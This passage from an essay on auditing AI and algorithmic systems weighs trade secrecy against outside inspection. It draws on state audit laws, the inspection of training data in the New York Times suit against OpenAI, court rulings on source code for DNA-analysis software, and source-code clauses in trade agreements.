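- *Virginia.* HB 797 only asks a state commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law.

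An earlier California law, SB 53, relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Of these state laws, only the Illinois law both requires an outside audit and sets rules on the auditor's access.

### Training data in the New York Times case

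Courts face the same conflict whenever one side in a lawsuit needs the other's secrets as evidence. A protective order can limit who sees the material and how they use it, so courts rarely have to choose between publishing all of it and publishing none.

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for training its models on the newspaper's articles. While the two sides were exchanging evidence, OpenAI let lawyers and experts for the Times and other newspapers search its training data. They worked on two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that OpenAI provided.

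In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court they had spent more than 150 hours on the search, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names. The lawyers said they could no longer use it to determine where the articles had been used to build the models, but had no reason to believe the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI denied that any files had been lost and blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested.

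So even a company's opponents in court can inspect its training data without publishing it. But OpenAI's opponents depended on its machines for their own working records. An auditor in the same position could ask a neutral party to host the machines, or at least to keep a copy of the results.

### Source code in criminal trials

Some owners argue that inspectors never need to see inside a system. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

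Criminal cases provide some evidence that an owner cannot refuse access to protect trade secrets. When a DNA sample contains material from several people, laboratories use software to calculate how strongly it points to a suspect. New York City's forensic laboratory wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and refused to show defendants the source code. In 2016, a federal judge in *United States v. Johnson* ordered the laboratory to give the code to the defence.

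The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations, which the laboratory had not disclosed. The laboratory stood by its results. At first, the judge's order kept the code confidential, so defendants in other cases couldn't use what Adams had learned. The code became public in 2017 after ProPublica asked the court to release it.

Someone who could only run samples through the program might have noticed a few odd results, but would have had trouble tracing them to a hidden rule. This case refutes the claim that testing is always better than reading code. It doesn't show that reading code is generally better, because it involves only one program, which is simpler than a modern AI model.

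Courts have disagreed about whether defendants can see the source code of TrueAllele, a commercial program. In 2015 a California appeals court refused a defendant access because he had not shown that he needed the code. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered access under a protective order in *State v. Pickett*, because it considered independent review of the code necessary to properly challenge the software's reliability. The courts differed on whether the validation studies were good enough without the code, but neither let anyone publish it.

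### Trade agreements

An owner might also appeal to international trade law. Several agreements forbid governments from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of letting it sell its software. This is meant to stop governments from passing the code to local competitors.

Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, is one of the broadest clauses. It covers source code and any algorithm expressed in it, but regulators and courts can still require a company to make the code available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case. They must protect the code against unauthorised disclosure.

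A financial regulator that suspected the lender of discrimination could probably rely on this exception. A law that made every foreign lender give its code to a private auditor before entering the market would be harder to defend, because the exception applies to regulators and courts acting in a specific case. A government could reduce the problem by having its regulator receive the code and appoint the auditor.

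An older clause in the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, covers only mass-market software and excludes critical infrastructure. It has no similar exception for regulators' investigations.

These clauses concern source code, and it isn't clear that they cover a model's weights, which no programmer wrote. The clauses don't restrict queries, interviews or access to test results. They are also less popular with governments than they once were. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for such a clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies.

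### What secrecy can justify

Trade secrecy is a good reason to limit how many people see the lender's formula, to exclude anyone who works for a rival, and to keep the coefficients out of the public report. Each limit reduces the risk to the lender while still letting someone outside the company check its claims.

Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to keep relevant material from every outsider. If the lender refuses to show anyone its formula, and the auditor can't obtain equivalent evidence from queries, nobody can test the lender's account of how the formula works. The more the lender relies on a secret to defend its decisions, the stronger the case for letting an independent person inspect that secret.

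The lender may still object to a particular request if the material is irrelevant or a less intrusive test would answer the question just as well. But someone other than the lender should decide whether the objection is sound, as the European court required in the credit agency's case.

If the lender refuses anyway and no law can compel it, the auditor can report the refusal without revealing any trade secret.
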